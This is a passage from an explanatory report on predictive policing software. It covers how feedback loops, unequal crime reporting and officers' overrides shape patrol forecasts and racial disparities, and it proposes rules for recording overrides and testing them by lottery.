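Reports from the public limit the problem because they add balls of both colours, whichever area the officer visits. When reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier area a long-run share of about 60 per cent, only slightly above the correct figure. This assumes that victims' reports reflect true crime rates in both areas.

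### Correcting for where patrols went

Ensign and colleagues correct the data by discarding a share of the crimes discovered in each area equal to that area's share of patrols. If area A gets 90 per cent of patrols and area B gets 10 per cent, the department discards 90 per cent of the crimes discovered in A and 10 per cent of those discovered in B. Suppose every patrol in either area would discover one crime. Out of 100 patrols, officers discover 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, and the department keeps 9 from each, so the records correctly show that the areas have equal crime.

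The correction worked in the urn simulations. When the researchers applied it to PredPol's published model, the predictions moved to around the right level but remained noisy.

Unrecorded overrides would break this correction, because the version for PredPol uses the model's predictions to calculate how many discovered crimes to discard. Suppose areas A and B are identical, and the model recommends A for 90 per cent of patrols, but officers divide their time equally. They discover 50 crimes in each area, and the department keeps 5 from A and 45 from B, so the two areas look very different in the data. The department needs to know where officers went, which Los Angeles had great difficulty measuring.

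The correction also cannot create information about places nobody visits. In the second week of the two-area example, all ten shifts were in A, so the department would discard all four crimes discovered there and still have no discoveries from B. The urn model does not account for patrols preventing crime, so the correction does not help with forecasts that look wrong because patrols prevented the predicted crimes.

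### Models that use only victims' reports

Predictive software can avoid much of this problem by excluding crimes that officers discover themselves, provided that the records show how police learned of each crime. PredPol said that it did not use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests, and Azavea said that HunchLab relied on crimes reported by victims. If the model in the two-area example excluded discovered crime, it would count 10 crimes in each area however officers divided their shifts, which would break the feedback loop.

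But a model without a feedback loop can still send patrols to the wrong places, because the share of crimes reported to the police varies between areas. Akpinar and colleagues tested this with simulated crimes based on a 2014 survey in Bogotá, Colombia, where 13 to 33 per cent of victims had reported the crime to the police, depending on the district. The researchers trained an aftershock model on only the reported crimes and had it choose 50 one-kilometre squares a day as hot spots.

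In Usaquén, where 13 per cent of victims reported crimes, the model predicted only 20 per cent as many hot spots as there really were, while in Kennedy, where 28 per cent did, it predicted 126 per cent as many. The lowest true crime rate at which the model marked a square as a hot spot was, on average, 2.7 times as high in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe as in Kennedy. A simple moving average gave similar results, so the problem was not limited to the aftershock model.

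Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate, to correct for unreported crime, gave many districts roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. If two squares each have four crimes, and by chance victims report two in one and none in the other, dividing both predictions by the same rate cannot recover the missing crimes. Police would need a reporting rate for every square, and no ordinary survey is large enough to provide one.

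In FRA's two-area simulation, unequal reporting put most patrols in the safer area when one area's reporting rate was more than double the other's and their true crime rates were close. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares a place's crime records with those of similar places to find unusual reporting patterns. The paper warns that an unusual pattern does not measure how much crime is missing, but a department could use it to decide where to check.

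Overrides can send patrols to places where crime goes unreported, but the crimes officers discover there will not enter a model that uses only victims' reports. A department that excludes discovered crime to stop a feedback loop therefore also loses a way to correct the model. Patrols might still affect the data indirectly if residents report more crime once they see officers regularly. Akpinar and colleagues think reporting rates may change with police presence, but they did not include this in their simulation.

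### Baltimore over 300 simulated days

Feedback loops are less regular when real crime patterns change. In their 2026 simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues gave each model data on past crimes, crimes the simulated officers detected and, in half of the scenarios, crimes the public reported. Patrols became more unevenly distributed between neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios with the aftershock model, six with the month-long density map and three with the year-long one.

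Accuracy also tended to fall over the 300 days in five of the eight scenarios for the aftershock model, compared with three for the year-long map. A longer memory seems to slow the feedback loop, which fits the urn model. The imbalance between groups of neighbourhoods grows steadily in the urn model, but here it sometimes shrank for a while when new crimes drew officers elsewhere. Semsar and colleagues expected it to grow again later.

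The simulation used one reporting rate for the whole city and did not account for patrols preventing crime. Its results are therefore better evidence of how different models react to discovered crime than of what would happen in Baltimore.

### When overrides help or harm later forecasts

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that a model can stay wrong indefinitely if it retrains only on cases it has selected. Applied to loans, their simplest example has ten applicants who would all repay. The model accepts one of them, that person repays, and retraining on the result makes the model more confident in its rule. The other nine get no loans, so the model never receives data showing that they would have repaid too.

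Patrol software has fewer gaps in its data than this lender because victims report crimes even from places without patrols. For crimes that nobody reports, though, the gap is much the same. In those cases, an override can improve later forecasts by sending an officer somewhere the model has rarely recommended. This could help at places like the corner store in *Where's the Crime?*, which did not stand out in calls to the police.

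Overrides help the model most when they take officers to many different places and the department records patrol time as well as crimes. Suppose officers spend 40 shifts in a favourite area and discover 8 offences, and spend 4 shifts in a neglected area and discover 2. The raw counts make the favourite area look four times as bad, but officers discovered only 0.2 offences per shift there, compared with 0.5 in the neglected area. A model trained only on crime records will wrongly choose the favourite area, because a patrol that finds no crime leaves no crime record.

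Overrides do the most harm when a team keeps returning to the same places to look for offences that enter the data only when police find them. Each visit adds evidence for what the team already believes, and the model's forecasts then reflect that belief. New officers who trust the map will follow their colleagues' old habits without knowing it. Calculating crimes per shift reduces this problem but does not remove it, since officers may visit a neglected area only on Friday nights, when they expect trouble.

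### Hit rates from boxes that officers chose

Comparing the boxes that officers visited with those they skipped is an unreliable way for a commander to judge either the software or the overrides. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 boxes, each with a 2 per cent chance of a reported crime, and officers visit half of them for reasons unrelated to risk. Patrol prevents 30 per cent of the crimes in the visited boxes, and officers discover eight other offences there, each in a different box with no reported crime.

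| Boxes | Reported crimes | Rate from reports | Discovered crimes | Rate from all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 skipped | 10 | 2.0% | 0 | 2.0% |
| 500 visited | 7 | 1.4% | 8 | 3.0% |

The skipped and patrolled boxes were equally risky, but either way of counting crimes would mislead the commander. Officers seem to have skipped the riskier boxes if the commander counts only reported crimes, and to have wisely skipped the safer ones if the commander counts all records.

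Officers' reasons for choosing boxes also distort the measured accuracy. If they visit only the boxes near bars and main roads, the hit rate there is a poor guide to the software's recommendations in quieter places. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients have the definitive examination. A doctor who refers only the patients who look ill for that examination will learn little about the people the test wrongly cleared.

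### What silent tests and random patrols repair

Silent tests, like those Mohler and colleagues ran, remove the distortion caused by officers acting on a forecast or choosing between its boxes. A department can run one cheaply by having the software save a second set of forecasts that officers don't receive, as PredPol did in the city Jabri studied after the list of crimes changed.

A silent test does not remove bias from the crime records. If officers usually patrol the places the model flags, they will discover crimes there that seem to confirm its forecasts. Counting only crimes reported by the public reduces this problem, but places where victims rarely report will still look safe. A silent test also cannot show whether patrolling the boxes would do any good.

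Randomizing some patrols can help with both problems. Each day, a department could use a lottery to withhold a few recommended boxes from officers and add a few that the model did not recommend. Comparing reported crime in the withheld boxes with crime in the recommended boxes that officers received would show how much crime patrols prevent. Patrolling the added boxes would show what officers discover in places the model does not recommend. Because the department sets the lottery's odds, it can adjust for how often each kind of place is chosen.

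The same method could test overrides. When neither place is urgent, a coin toss could determine whether the officer goes to the recommended box or the place they prefer. Over many tosses, officers' preferred places could no longer look better or worse just because officers spent more time there.

The lottery needs many boxes because crime in any one of them is rare. With the rates in the table, 2 per cent without patrol and 1.4 per cent with it, researchers would need about 4,900 withheld boxes, and five times as many delivered ones, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Ten districts that each withheld 4 of their 24 boxes a day would reach those numbers in about four months. At these rates, about 29 crimes that a patrol might have prevented would occur in the withheld boxes. A department could reduce that harm by leaving boxes where it expects a shooting out of the lottery,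 but it would then learn nothing about the effect of patrol in those boxes.

If a department records the odds behind random changes to patrol recommendations, such as HunchLab's in Philadelphia, it can use them as an experiment at little extra cost. This works only if officers patrol the randomly selected squares. If they skip the ones that look pointless, the department is again comparing places that officers chose to patrol with places they chose to skip.

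## How overrides can add, correct or hide bias

Suppose a city audits its patrol software to see whether it treats two neighbourhoods equally. Both have the same amount of crime, but X is mostly Black and Y is mostly white. The auditor looks at 100 recommendations, finds 50 for each neighbourhood, and reports that the software is unbiased.

But officers declined 20 of the recommendations for Y and went to X instead, and declined 5 of those for X and went to Y. X therefore got 65 patrols (50 − 5 + 20) and Y got 35. The auditor was right about the software, but X still got nearly twice as many patrols as Y.

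An auditor could not see this from the overall override rate. Officers declined 25 per cent of all recommendations, which would have left the split unchanged if they had declined equal numbers in each neighbourhood. The auditor has to count the neighbourhoods separately to find that officers declined 40 per cent of the recommendations for Y and 10 per cent of those for X. Even that difference doesn't prove prejudice, because roadworks might have closed half of Y that month.

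Overrides can also correct for a biased model. Suppose residents of neighbourhood X report a larger share of crimes than residents of neighbourhood Y, so the software recommends X 70 times and Y 30 times. Officers know that many burglaries in Y go unreported, so they redirect 25 patrols from X to Y. They also redirect 5 from Y to X, which leaves each neighbourhood with 50. An audit of the software would still find the bias, even though officers had removed it from the actual patrols. If the department then ordered officers to follow every recommendation, patrols would return to the biased 70–30 split.

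### Forecasts in 38 places

The main evidence of uneven forecasts comes from PredPol reports that journalists found on an unsecured server. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), a joint investigation with Gizmodo, covers 5.9 million forecasts for 38 American police agencies over nearly three years. The journalists matched the forecast boxes to census block groups, which usually have 600 to 3,000 residents. For each agency, they compared the 5 per cent of block groups that had the most forecasts to its whole jurisdiction.

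In at least 32 of the 38 places, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted block groups than of the whole area. In at least 28, white residents made up a larger share of the least-targeted block groups than of the whole area. Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino Neighborhoods* (2021) reports that, on average, the Black share of the most-targeted block groups was 28 per cent higher than that of the whole area, and the Latino share was 16 per cent higher. For example, if Black residents made up 20 per cent of the whole area, a share 28 per cent higher would be about 26 per cent. The difference was far larger in some places, such as Portage, Michigan, where the Black share of the most-targeted block groups was nine times the city's.

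Block groups are much larger than prediction boxes, so block-group figures can mislead in either direction. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions were for car parks at shops and sports fields in affluent white neighbourhoods, and the analysis counted them towards the people living nearby. But the journalists examined 135 block groups whose population had changed little since the 2010 census. In about two-thirds of them, the block with the most predictions had a larger Black or Latino share than the typical block in the same group.

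These figures show a disparity, but not how much of it was error. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said that the boxes went to places where residents reported more crime. The journalists did not check the forecasts against later crimes. If the most-targeted neighbourhoods had more victims, more patrol there might be what those victims needed.

Reporting rates probably account for some of the gap. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics has repeatedly found that white victims of violent crime are less likely to go to the police than Black or Latino victims. It has also found that people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12 per cent less often than people earning $25,000 or less. That difference is small compared with the one in Portage, but software that marks only the highest-ranked squares can magnify it.

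An uneven forecast affects residents only if officers act on it, and The Markup found little sign that they did. Plainfield's records showed that officers responded to less than 2 per cent of the forecasts, though the records may be incomplete. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, never gave the forecasts to individual officers. Among the departments that released arrest records, the journalists found no strong link between the number of forecasts for a block and the number of arrests there from week to week. The most-targeted neighbourhoods had high arrest rates, but the software seems mostly to have recommended places where officers were already making arrests.

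### Where officers spend their shifts

Officers can also patrol unevenly without any forecast. In *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2023) used anonymous phone data to follow 9,833 officers in 21 large American cities over ten months of 2017. To identify officers, they took phones that regularly visited a police station and looked for days when a phone went from home to the station, around the city, back to the station and home again. They treated the time between the two station visits as a patrol shift, and added up the hours that officers spent in each block group.

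Within a city, officers spent about 5 per cent more time in a neighbourhood for every additional 10 percentage points in its Black share of the population. When Chen and colleagues accounted for population, income, education, homicides and the rate at which residents returned census forms, a rough measure of community ties, the difference fell to just over 3 per cent. These factors therefore explained about a third of the difference for Black neighbourhoods, a similar part for Hispanic neighbourhoods and all of it for Asian ones.

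By these estimates, a neighbourhood that is 90 per cent Black would get about 30 per cent more police time than one that is 10 per cent Black but otherwise similar. The audit example, in which X got 86 per cent more patrols than Y, therefore exaggerates the typical difference, although the difference is well above average in some cities and almost zero in others.

The study does not measure overrides. It has no data on what software or commanders recommended, and it counts the whole shift, including time on radio calls. Homicides are also a crude measure of people's need for police. Chen and colleagues added calls to 311, New York's non-emergency line, to their analysis, but these did not explain the extra police time in Black neighbourhoods. Emergency calls might have explained more.

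Chen and colleagues attribute the unexplained difference to decisions by commanders and officers, but cannot separate the two. The timing of the disparity offers a weak clue to which is responsible. UCLA Anderson Review's *Smartphone Records Reveal Racial Disparities in Neighborhood Policing*, which summarises an earlier version of the study covering 23 cities, reports generally no racial skew in the first hour of a shift and suggests that patrol assignments may therefore not be the cause. In the published appendix, the disparity for Black neighbourhoods was greatest about halfway through the shift and then declined. This would fit officers choosing for themselves after leaving the station. But the pattern could also arise because every shift starts at a station and later calls help determine where officers go.

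In the six cities with suitable records, differences in how much time police spent in each neighbourhood accounted for 57 per cent of the gap in arrests between neighbourhoods with more and fewer Black residents. Differences in arrests per hour of police time accounted for the other 43 per cent. Overrides that move patrols to neighbourhoods with more Black residents could therefore widen a racial gap in arrests even if officers treated everyone they met in the same way.

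### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no sign that PredPol's method had changed the racial make-up of arrests. It compared arrests in the Los Angeles field trial on days when officers had the model's map with arrests on days when they had the analyst's. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes marked on the maps.

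Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on days when they used the model's map. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to there being more crime in the model's boxes. The number of arrests per crime was about the same for both maps in two divisions, and lower for the model's map in Foothill. Total arrests across each division did not rise.

Even when the racial shares of arrests are equal, they can hide a change for the people who live in the boxes. If officers make 10 arrests in the analyst's boxes and 8 are of Black or Latino people, the share is 80 per cent. If they make 20 in the model's boxes and 16 are of Black or Latino people, the share is still 80 per cent, but twice as many Black and Latino people have been arrested there.

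The test also could not detect any bias that the model shared with the analysts' maps, because it only compared the two. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether arrests were biased on either the model's days or the analysts' days, and that they had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Jabri instead compared having PredPol boxes with having none, and found some signs of a wider racial gap in arrests.

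Officers' own choices could also have hidden a difference between the maps. If officers spent most of the shift outside the boxes, arrests across the division would look much the same whichever map they had, even if one map was badly skewed. The trial tested the maps as officers used them, so it does not show what would happen in a department that enforced the recommendations.

Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they had a financial interest in the answer, but their conclusion is fairly narrow. It covers one model, three property crimes and data on reported crime. They expected worse results if a department used arrest data or forecast crimes that depend on officers' discretion.

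The Los Angeles police drew a much broader conclusion, saying in a statement to CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence making racial profiling worse?* that the study showed PredPol did not lead to over-policing or under-policing of minority communities. The study had no measure of how much policing those communities should have, so it could not show that.

### Same score, different treatment

Selective overrides are easier to see in court records, because researchers can compare people with the same score. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not demand money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. The scores were not new. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants just below the cut-off for high risk.

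In an earlier version of the paper, Albright found that the recommendation widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because judges departed from it more often for Black defendants. Megan Stevenson, who had studied the same reform, told The Intercept (2020) that judges interpreted "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones.

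In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) examined sentencing in Virginia, where judges also had risk scores. In the 2019 version, they reported that judges were more likely to follow the score's recommendations for leniency when the defendant was white. The latest abstracts of both papers omit these racial findings, which is a reason to trust them less than the papers' main results.

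Virginia's judges also used their discretion to give young people shorter sentences than they would have received under strict use of the score, which treated youth as a sign of risk. Many people would welcome that, although following the score strictly would also have meant less imprisonment overall. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes a clearer case of correction in Pennsylvania, where an algorithm for screening reports of child neglect recommended investigating Black and white families at different rates. The staff who took the calls reduced that difference by considering each case as a whole.

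Patrol officers could follow recommendations selectively in the same way, treating a box in one neighbourhood as a sensible precaution and an equally risky box in another as a waste of time. But several things about the courts do not carry over:

- A judge decides about a particular person, whose race is on record. An officer chooses a place, and people of different races live there or pass through.
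- Release is plainly better for a defendant than jail. More patrol can bring a neighbourhood protection, unwanted stops, or both.
- A judge has to decide every case. An officer may miss a box because of a radio call, so a gap in visits can arise without any overrides.
- Kentucky's judges saw a risk label that they could read differently for different people. Most patrol maps show only boxes, with no level of risk.

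A fair comparison for patrol would use boxes in different neighbourhoods with the same forecast risk, on shifts when officers were free to visit them. None of the patrol studies made that comparison.

### Who answers for a patrol

An officer who wants to patrol neighbourhood X can often cite the software's recommendation instead of overriding it. Suppose the map shows ten boxes in each of two neighbourhoods, X and Y, and a crew has time to visit five. If the crew visits five boxes in X every night, it has followed five recommendations, and it seems to have missed the other fifteen boxes for lack of time. The records show no overrides, even though the crew never patrols Y.

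The software flags some places so often that a police visit at almost any time would seem to follow its recommendation. At Buena Vista, a low-income housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, PredPol produced about 2,900 forecasts in 29 months, or more than three a day. The deputy police chief told The Markup that officers spent a lot of time there because of police programmes aimed at the complex, not because of the forecasts. He volunteered that explanation, but an officer who didn't want to discuss those programmes could have cited the forecasts instead.

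Robert Cheetham, the creator of HunchLab, said his company worried that officers would use patrol maps as "an excuse for being around too much". He had not measured how often this happened. Albright's study of bail offers some support for his concern. She argues that Kentucky's judges became more lenient when a recommendation backed their decision because whoever designed it would share the blame for a mistake. Some of those judges may have wanted to be lenient all along. A recommended box could give an officer similar cover for a patrol that colleagues or residents might otherwise question.

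Police leaders can use the software in the same way. David Reynoso, the police chief of El Monte, California, told CBS News that with PredPol his department was "taking off the human factor". But people still chose which crimes to forecast, which boxes to visit and whom to stop there.

When somebody challenges the software, the police force can respond that the officer made the final decision. Green argues that requiring human oversight lets public bodies and vendors praise an algorithm as more objective than people, then answer criticism by saying that a person makes the decision. Austria's employment service, for example, promoted its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected.

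Green's main police example is facial recognition in Detroit, where officers arrested a Black man after the software matched him to the wrong face. The police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the chief said that facial recognition had not failed. The detectives had done a poor job, but the chief himself had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department, not the detectives, had still chosen to use it.

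Vendors can also pass responsibility to the police. PredPol advised departments not to forecast drug crimes, but The Markup found that four had done so. MacDonald replied that departments decide for themselves how to use the software. The police chief in Piscataway, New Jersey, one of the four, did not recall receiving the advice.

People outside the force can rarely check any of these accounts. In February 2019, a Los Angeles officer stopped Corey Moses, a Black man, for smoking in a no-smoking area near a train station. The officer found a warrant over an unpaid fare-evasion fine, and Moses spent the night in jail. PredPol had a forecast for that place and time, but the department did not answer when The Markup asked whether the officer was there because of the forecast. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers said nobody tells its members when forecasts lead to charges. An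 association of prosecutors asked some of its members, and none had heard of forecasts being part of a case.

The officer decided to stop a man over a cigarette, whether or not the forecast brought the officer to the station. If it did, the department shares responsibility for the officer being there.

In one audit example, the software recommended X and Y equally but officers patrolled X more, so the imbalance came from officers' choices and changing the model would not have fixed it. In another, the software recommended X 70 times out of 100, so the imbalance was in the recommendations and blaming officers would have been unfair. The force is responsible in both cases because it chose the software and supervises the officers.

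### Would a fair model correct biased officers?

Selten and colleagues found that Dutch officers were less inclined to follow advice that contradicted their own judgement. Supporters of patrol software often hope that even-handed recommendations will correct officers' bias, which requires biased officers to follow advice they disagree with.

Suppose that without software, officers would patrol X 80 times out of 100 and Y 20 times, although crime is equal. The city then buys software that recommends each neighbourhood 50 times, and its choice on any shift has nothing to do with what the officers would have preferred. The two will disagree on 50 shifts. On 40 of them, officers prefer X and the software recommends Y, and on the other 10 it is the other way round. The result depends on what officers do when they disagree:

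| When the software disagrees with them, officers | Patrols in X | Patrols in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Never give way | 80 | 20 |
| Give way half the time | 65 | 35 |
| Always give way | 50 | 50 |
| Give way only when it recommends X | 90 | 10 |

If officers override the software whenever they disagree with it, it has no effect on where they patrol, even though half the patrols will match its recommendations. A department could easily mistake those matches for partial success.

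If officers accept half the recommendations they disagree with, they decline 20 for Y and 5 for X, as in the audit. These overrides add a gap of 30 patrols compared with the recommendations, but the software has still halved the gap of 60 that existed before it was introduced. An auditor who knew only the recommendations and the patrols could not tell whether the city had a successful reform or a new problem. The auditor would also need a record of where officers went before the software arrived, or where they would have gone without it.

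The last row resembles what happened in Kentucky, where a recommendation changed many decisions but apparently helped white defendants more. If officers accept advice that sends them to X and reject advice that sends them to Y, even an unbiased model makes patrols more unequal than before.

It is hard to say which row is closest to real patrols, because the Dutch experiment did not test whether officers favoured some neighbourhoods. The first row is probably too pessimistic, since the Dutch officers accepted some of the advice they disagreed with. Kentucky's judges also changed their decisions substantially.

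People also disagree about what a fair model would recommend. PredPol's founders calculated in 2018 that their algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. They devised a version that spread patrols more evenly, but its forecasts matched later crime reports less well. The company did not adopt it, and MacDonald said it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. Cheetham said HunchLab did even out the number of predictions between neighbourhoods.

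When software evens out its predictions, an officer who moves patrols back towards X might be acting on prejudice or responding to a real difference in crime. The audit example rules out the second explanation only because it assumes that X and Y have equal crime. A real auditor would have to estimate crime in each, mostly from incomplete police records.

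## Rules for permitting, recording and reviewing overrides

Officers will sometimes patrol outside the recommended area whether or not their department has a rule about it. The department can decide how strictly officers must follow recommendations and whether anyone learns why they didn't.

### Four ways to give a recommendation

| Design | Uptake | Local knowledge | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
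| Binding assignment | Probably the highest, though far from complete | Officers need permission to act on it | The commander answers for the patrol |
| Choice among the top few boxes | Untested | Officers use it within the list | Shared, if the department logs the choice |
| Free choice after a briefing | Probably low | Officers use it freely but rarely record it | Hard to assign to anyone |
| Prompt during the shift | Untested | Officers use it, and their replies record it | The officer answers for the reply |

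Binding assignment does not guarantee that officers stay in their assigned areas, as the dedicated crews in Philadelphia showed. It also delays officers from acting on local knowledge. For example, a crew that finds the car park it was assigned to patrol fenced off has to reach a sergeant before it can move.

Officers' willingness to follow direction depends partly on their work. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) draws on interviews with 27 people who built or managed predictive systems for public bodies in five countries. The former head of a national predictive policing strategy said that helicopter pilots disliked software telling them where to fly, but motorcycle officers were happy to follow a sequence of high-risk locations because they caught one offender after another, which was why they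 had joined. Patrol boxes are usually quiet, so officers in cars are more likely to react like the pilots.

The lead developer on another project, in a large city, let officers see the top few predictions and choose among them, so an officer could pick the third if it seemed the most likely. The developer hoped this would increase uptake but gave no figures.

A short list also limits the damage from a bad choice. Suppose the top three boxes have forecasts of 4, 3.5 and 3 per cent. An officer who wrongly picks the third gives up one percentage point in the forecast chance of a crime. Under the override rule, a cue about 1.35 times as likely before a crime as on other evenings is enough to justify that pick. Officers can therefore act on weaker cues without sending a car to a box with a very low forecast.

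A crew that never overrides a recommendation can still favour one neighbourhood when it chooses among the recommended patrol boxes, so the department has to log which box the crew picked and which it passed over.

An ethics committee gave a regional police department the opposite advice, telling staff to work in order down a list that ranked people by their vulnerability as victims. Following the order makes more sense for victims than for patrol boxes, because skipping the second name leaves a particular person without help, whereas two boxes at 4 and 3.5 per cent are nearly interchangeable. The department's analytics lead also told Veale and colleagues that professional judgement always overrides the system, so it is unclear what staff should do when they disagree with the order of the list.

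When an officer is free and close to a box, the software can send a prompt that is a question rather than an order. It could ask where the officer plans to patrol before showing the recommendation. Green cites research in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing it. The answers would also show where officers would have gone without the software, which the auditor in the earlier example needed to know. But officers will probably stop reading the prompts if they get one at every free moment.

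For ordinary shifts, the best default seems to be to let officers choose from a short list of recommended locations and log their choice. Binding assignments are easier to justify for a few days after a shooting, when the risk is serious and brief, if the department can spare a car.

### The override record

A usable record needs five entries. This one is for the officer who parked by the garages instead of the shops:

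| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Box declined | Row of shops, 8 to 10 p.m. |
| Place chosen | Garage block four streets away |
| Reason | Caretaker found forced locks two nights running |
| Could the model have known? | No, nobody filed a crime report |
| Time of entry | 7.52 p.m. |

The time of the entry matters because people remember events differently once they know what happened. If somebody breaks into a garage at nine, an officer writing at midnight may remember a vague unease as a firm warning. The system should record the time automatically and lock the entry, so that anything the officer adds later appears as a separate note.

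Officers should give a reason for the override that another person could check, if they have one. If an officer cites what a caretaker told them, for example, a sergeant can phone the caretaker. The form should also accept reasons nobody can check, such as a bad feeling about some garages, or officers will invent something that sounds better.

Officers can say whether a fact could have been in the model's data only if they know roughly what data it uses. Some agencies prefer to keep that from their staff. The analytics lead at one tax agency told Veale and colleagues that auditors did not see the risk indicators for individual cases because they might investigate according to those indicators instead of the model's output. A police department can avoid most of this problem by telling officers which kinds of record the model uses and when it last ran, but not how much each kind of record counts.

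Recording an override has to be quick, or officers will skip it. The dispatch system already records when a car was on a call, so officers shouldn't have to explain those absences. Location data can confirm where the car went. The officer would only need to supply the reason and the answer about the model, which could take less than a minute.

Recording the place chosen also helps the modellers. The police lead of the large-city project said the probability of a correct forecast "just tanked" in the first four weeks of the trial because patrols had moved or dispersed the crime. The team began feeding the model data on which officers went out and what they did, and re-evaluated it every two or three weeks. By the third update, the probability of a correct forecast had started to recover. This account comes from one person, who gave no figures.

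Analysts and commanders should fill in the same record when they drop a box before the briefing. In one national project, local intelligence officers checked the map against what they knew, for example that the local government had just changed all the locks in a building. That is a good reason to remove a box, and a colleague can verify it. But the checking may get worse as a system spreads. A developer on a different project said that in some new precincts the person checking the maps was not quite qualified.

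### Separating missing data from values

A supervisor can sort most reasons for an override by asking whether the officer would still object to the recommended patrol area if the software had included the information the officer cites. If not, the model was missing relevant data. If so, the officer disagrees with the patrol's purpose or its effect on people, and more data won't settle that disagreement.

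| Officer's reason | Would the objection remain? | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| The bar closed last week | No | The analyst who maintains the model's data |
| Records put the burglaries at the wrong end of the road | No | Records staff |
| Patrols here keep leading to stops of the same teenagers | Yes | The sergeant, then the commander if it continues |
| Cycle thefts should not outrank stabbings | Yes | Whoever sets the weights, under a policy the council has approved |
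| Nothing ever happens there | Unclear | Nobody yet, because it needs a test |

Missing data can skew a forecast even when every record is correct. A modeller in a regional police department told Veale and colleagues about a model of human trafficking hot spots. After a tip, investigators had looked into car washes, and the model then predicted trafficking only at car washes. An officer who objects that "we only find it there because we only look there" has identified a fault, but records staff have no wrong entry to correct. The modeller has to account for where investigators looked or withdraw the forecast.

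The same modeller had a model that predicted when children go missing. One woman phoned whenever her child was out after ten at night, and the child was usually fine half an hour later, so the model predicted that children would go missing at ten. The modeller removed her calls from the data by hand. That was probably sensible, but each correction needs its own record, with a reason and a review date, so that later modellers know why the data look odd. A correction for a closed bar also needs an end date.

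Officers need to see that their reports have results. An officer who reports that a bar has closed and is sent to the same box the next week will probably stop reporting. The national project held a weekly meeting of patrol officers, managers and intelligence officers, and a meeting like that would be a good place to tell officers which reports had led to a change.

A value objection from one officer may reflect only that officer's preferences. The same objection from a dozen officers on different shifts is a reason for the commander to review the setting, though it could also reflect a shared prejudice. To check for this, supervisors should count declined boxes by neighbourhood. They should also judge each reason before looking up whether a crime occurred, because one night's result is almost no evidence of whether the decision was sound.

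A department could go further and require a supervisor's approval for every override. Green lists written justification and supervisor approval among the measures that researchers should evaluate. On patrol, this requirement could fail because an officer who has to phone a sergeant to decline a box, but can drive past it without saying anything, will do the latter. Approval suits binding assignments, where an unvisited box is easy to notice. In the other designs, it would probably lead officers to ignore recommendations without explaining why.

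### A lottery for override requests

When officers have hunches that nobody can check, the department can test many of them by granting some override requests at random and refusing the rest.

1. The officer enters the declined box, the preferred place and the reason.
2. Urgent calls, threats to anyone's safety and facts that a colleague can verify are exempt, and the officer goes at once.
3. For every other request, the software makes a random draw. In half the cases the officer goes to the preferred place, and in the other half to the recommended box.
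4. The department counts the crimes that the public reports in both places during the shift.

When an override request is refused, the officer's preferred place gets no extra patrol, and when one is granted, the box the model recommended gets none. Comparing crime in these two sets of places shows whether officers or the model predicted better, without extra patrols affecting the result.

The number of shifts needed in each group is approximately:

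$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

- $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances of a crime per shift in the two kinds of place.
- 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent.
- 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

If crime occurs on 6 per cent of shifts in the officers' places and 4 per cent in the boxes, the department needs 7.84 × 0.0948 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,860, shifts in each group, which means 3,720 requests. At one request per officer per week, 100 officers would make that many in about 37 weeks, and 20 officers would take about three and a half years. The total depends heavily on the size of the gap. Rates of 8 and 4 per cent would require about 550 shifts in each group, while 5 and 4 per cent would require about 6,700.

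It is much harder to show that honouring requests reduces crime. Suppose patrol prevents 30 per cent of crime wherever it goes. For every 100 honoured requests, there would be 4 crimes in the boxes and 4.2 in the officers' places, or 8.2 in total. For every 100 refused requests, there would be 2.8 in the boxes and 6 in the officers' places, or 8.8 in total. Detecting that difference would take around 34,000 shifts in each group. A department can realistically find out who predicts better, but it would have to estimate the effect on crime from separate evidence of how much crime patrol prevents.

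By the same figures, if officers predict better than the model, refusing their requests over 1,860 shifts would lead to about 11 more crimes than honouring them all. If the model is the better predictor, honouring the requests would lead to more crimes instead.

Officers could spoil the test by describing hunches as emergencies, so somebody should check a sample of the exempt requests. Some officers may lose the draw and go to their preferred place anyway. The analyst should still count those shifts as refused, because reclassifying them would let officers' choices affect a comparison that depends on chance. Their visits would prevent some crime there and make the officers look like slightly worse predictors than they are. Officers may also stop asking once they learn that half of all requests fail. A department can reduce that risk by running the lottery for a fixed period and publishing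 the results.

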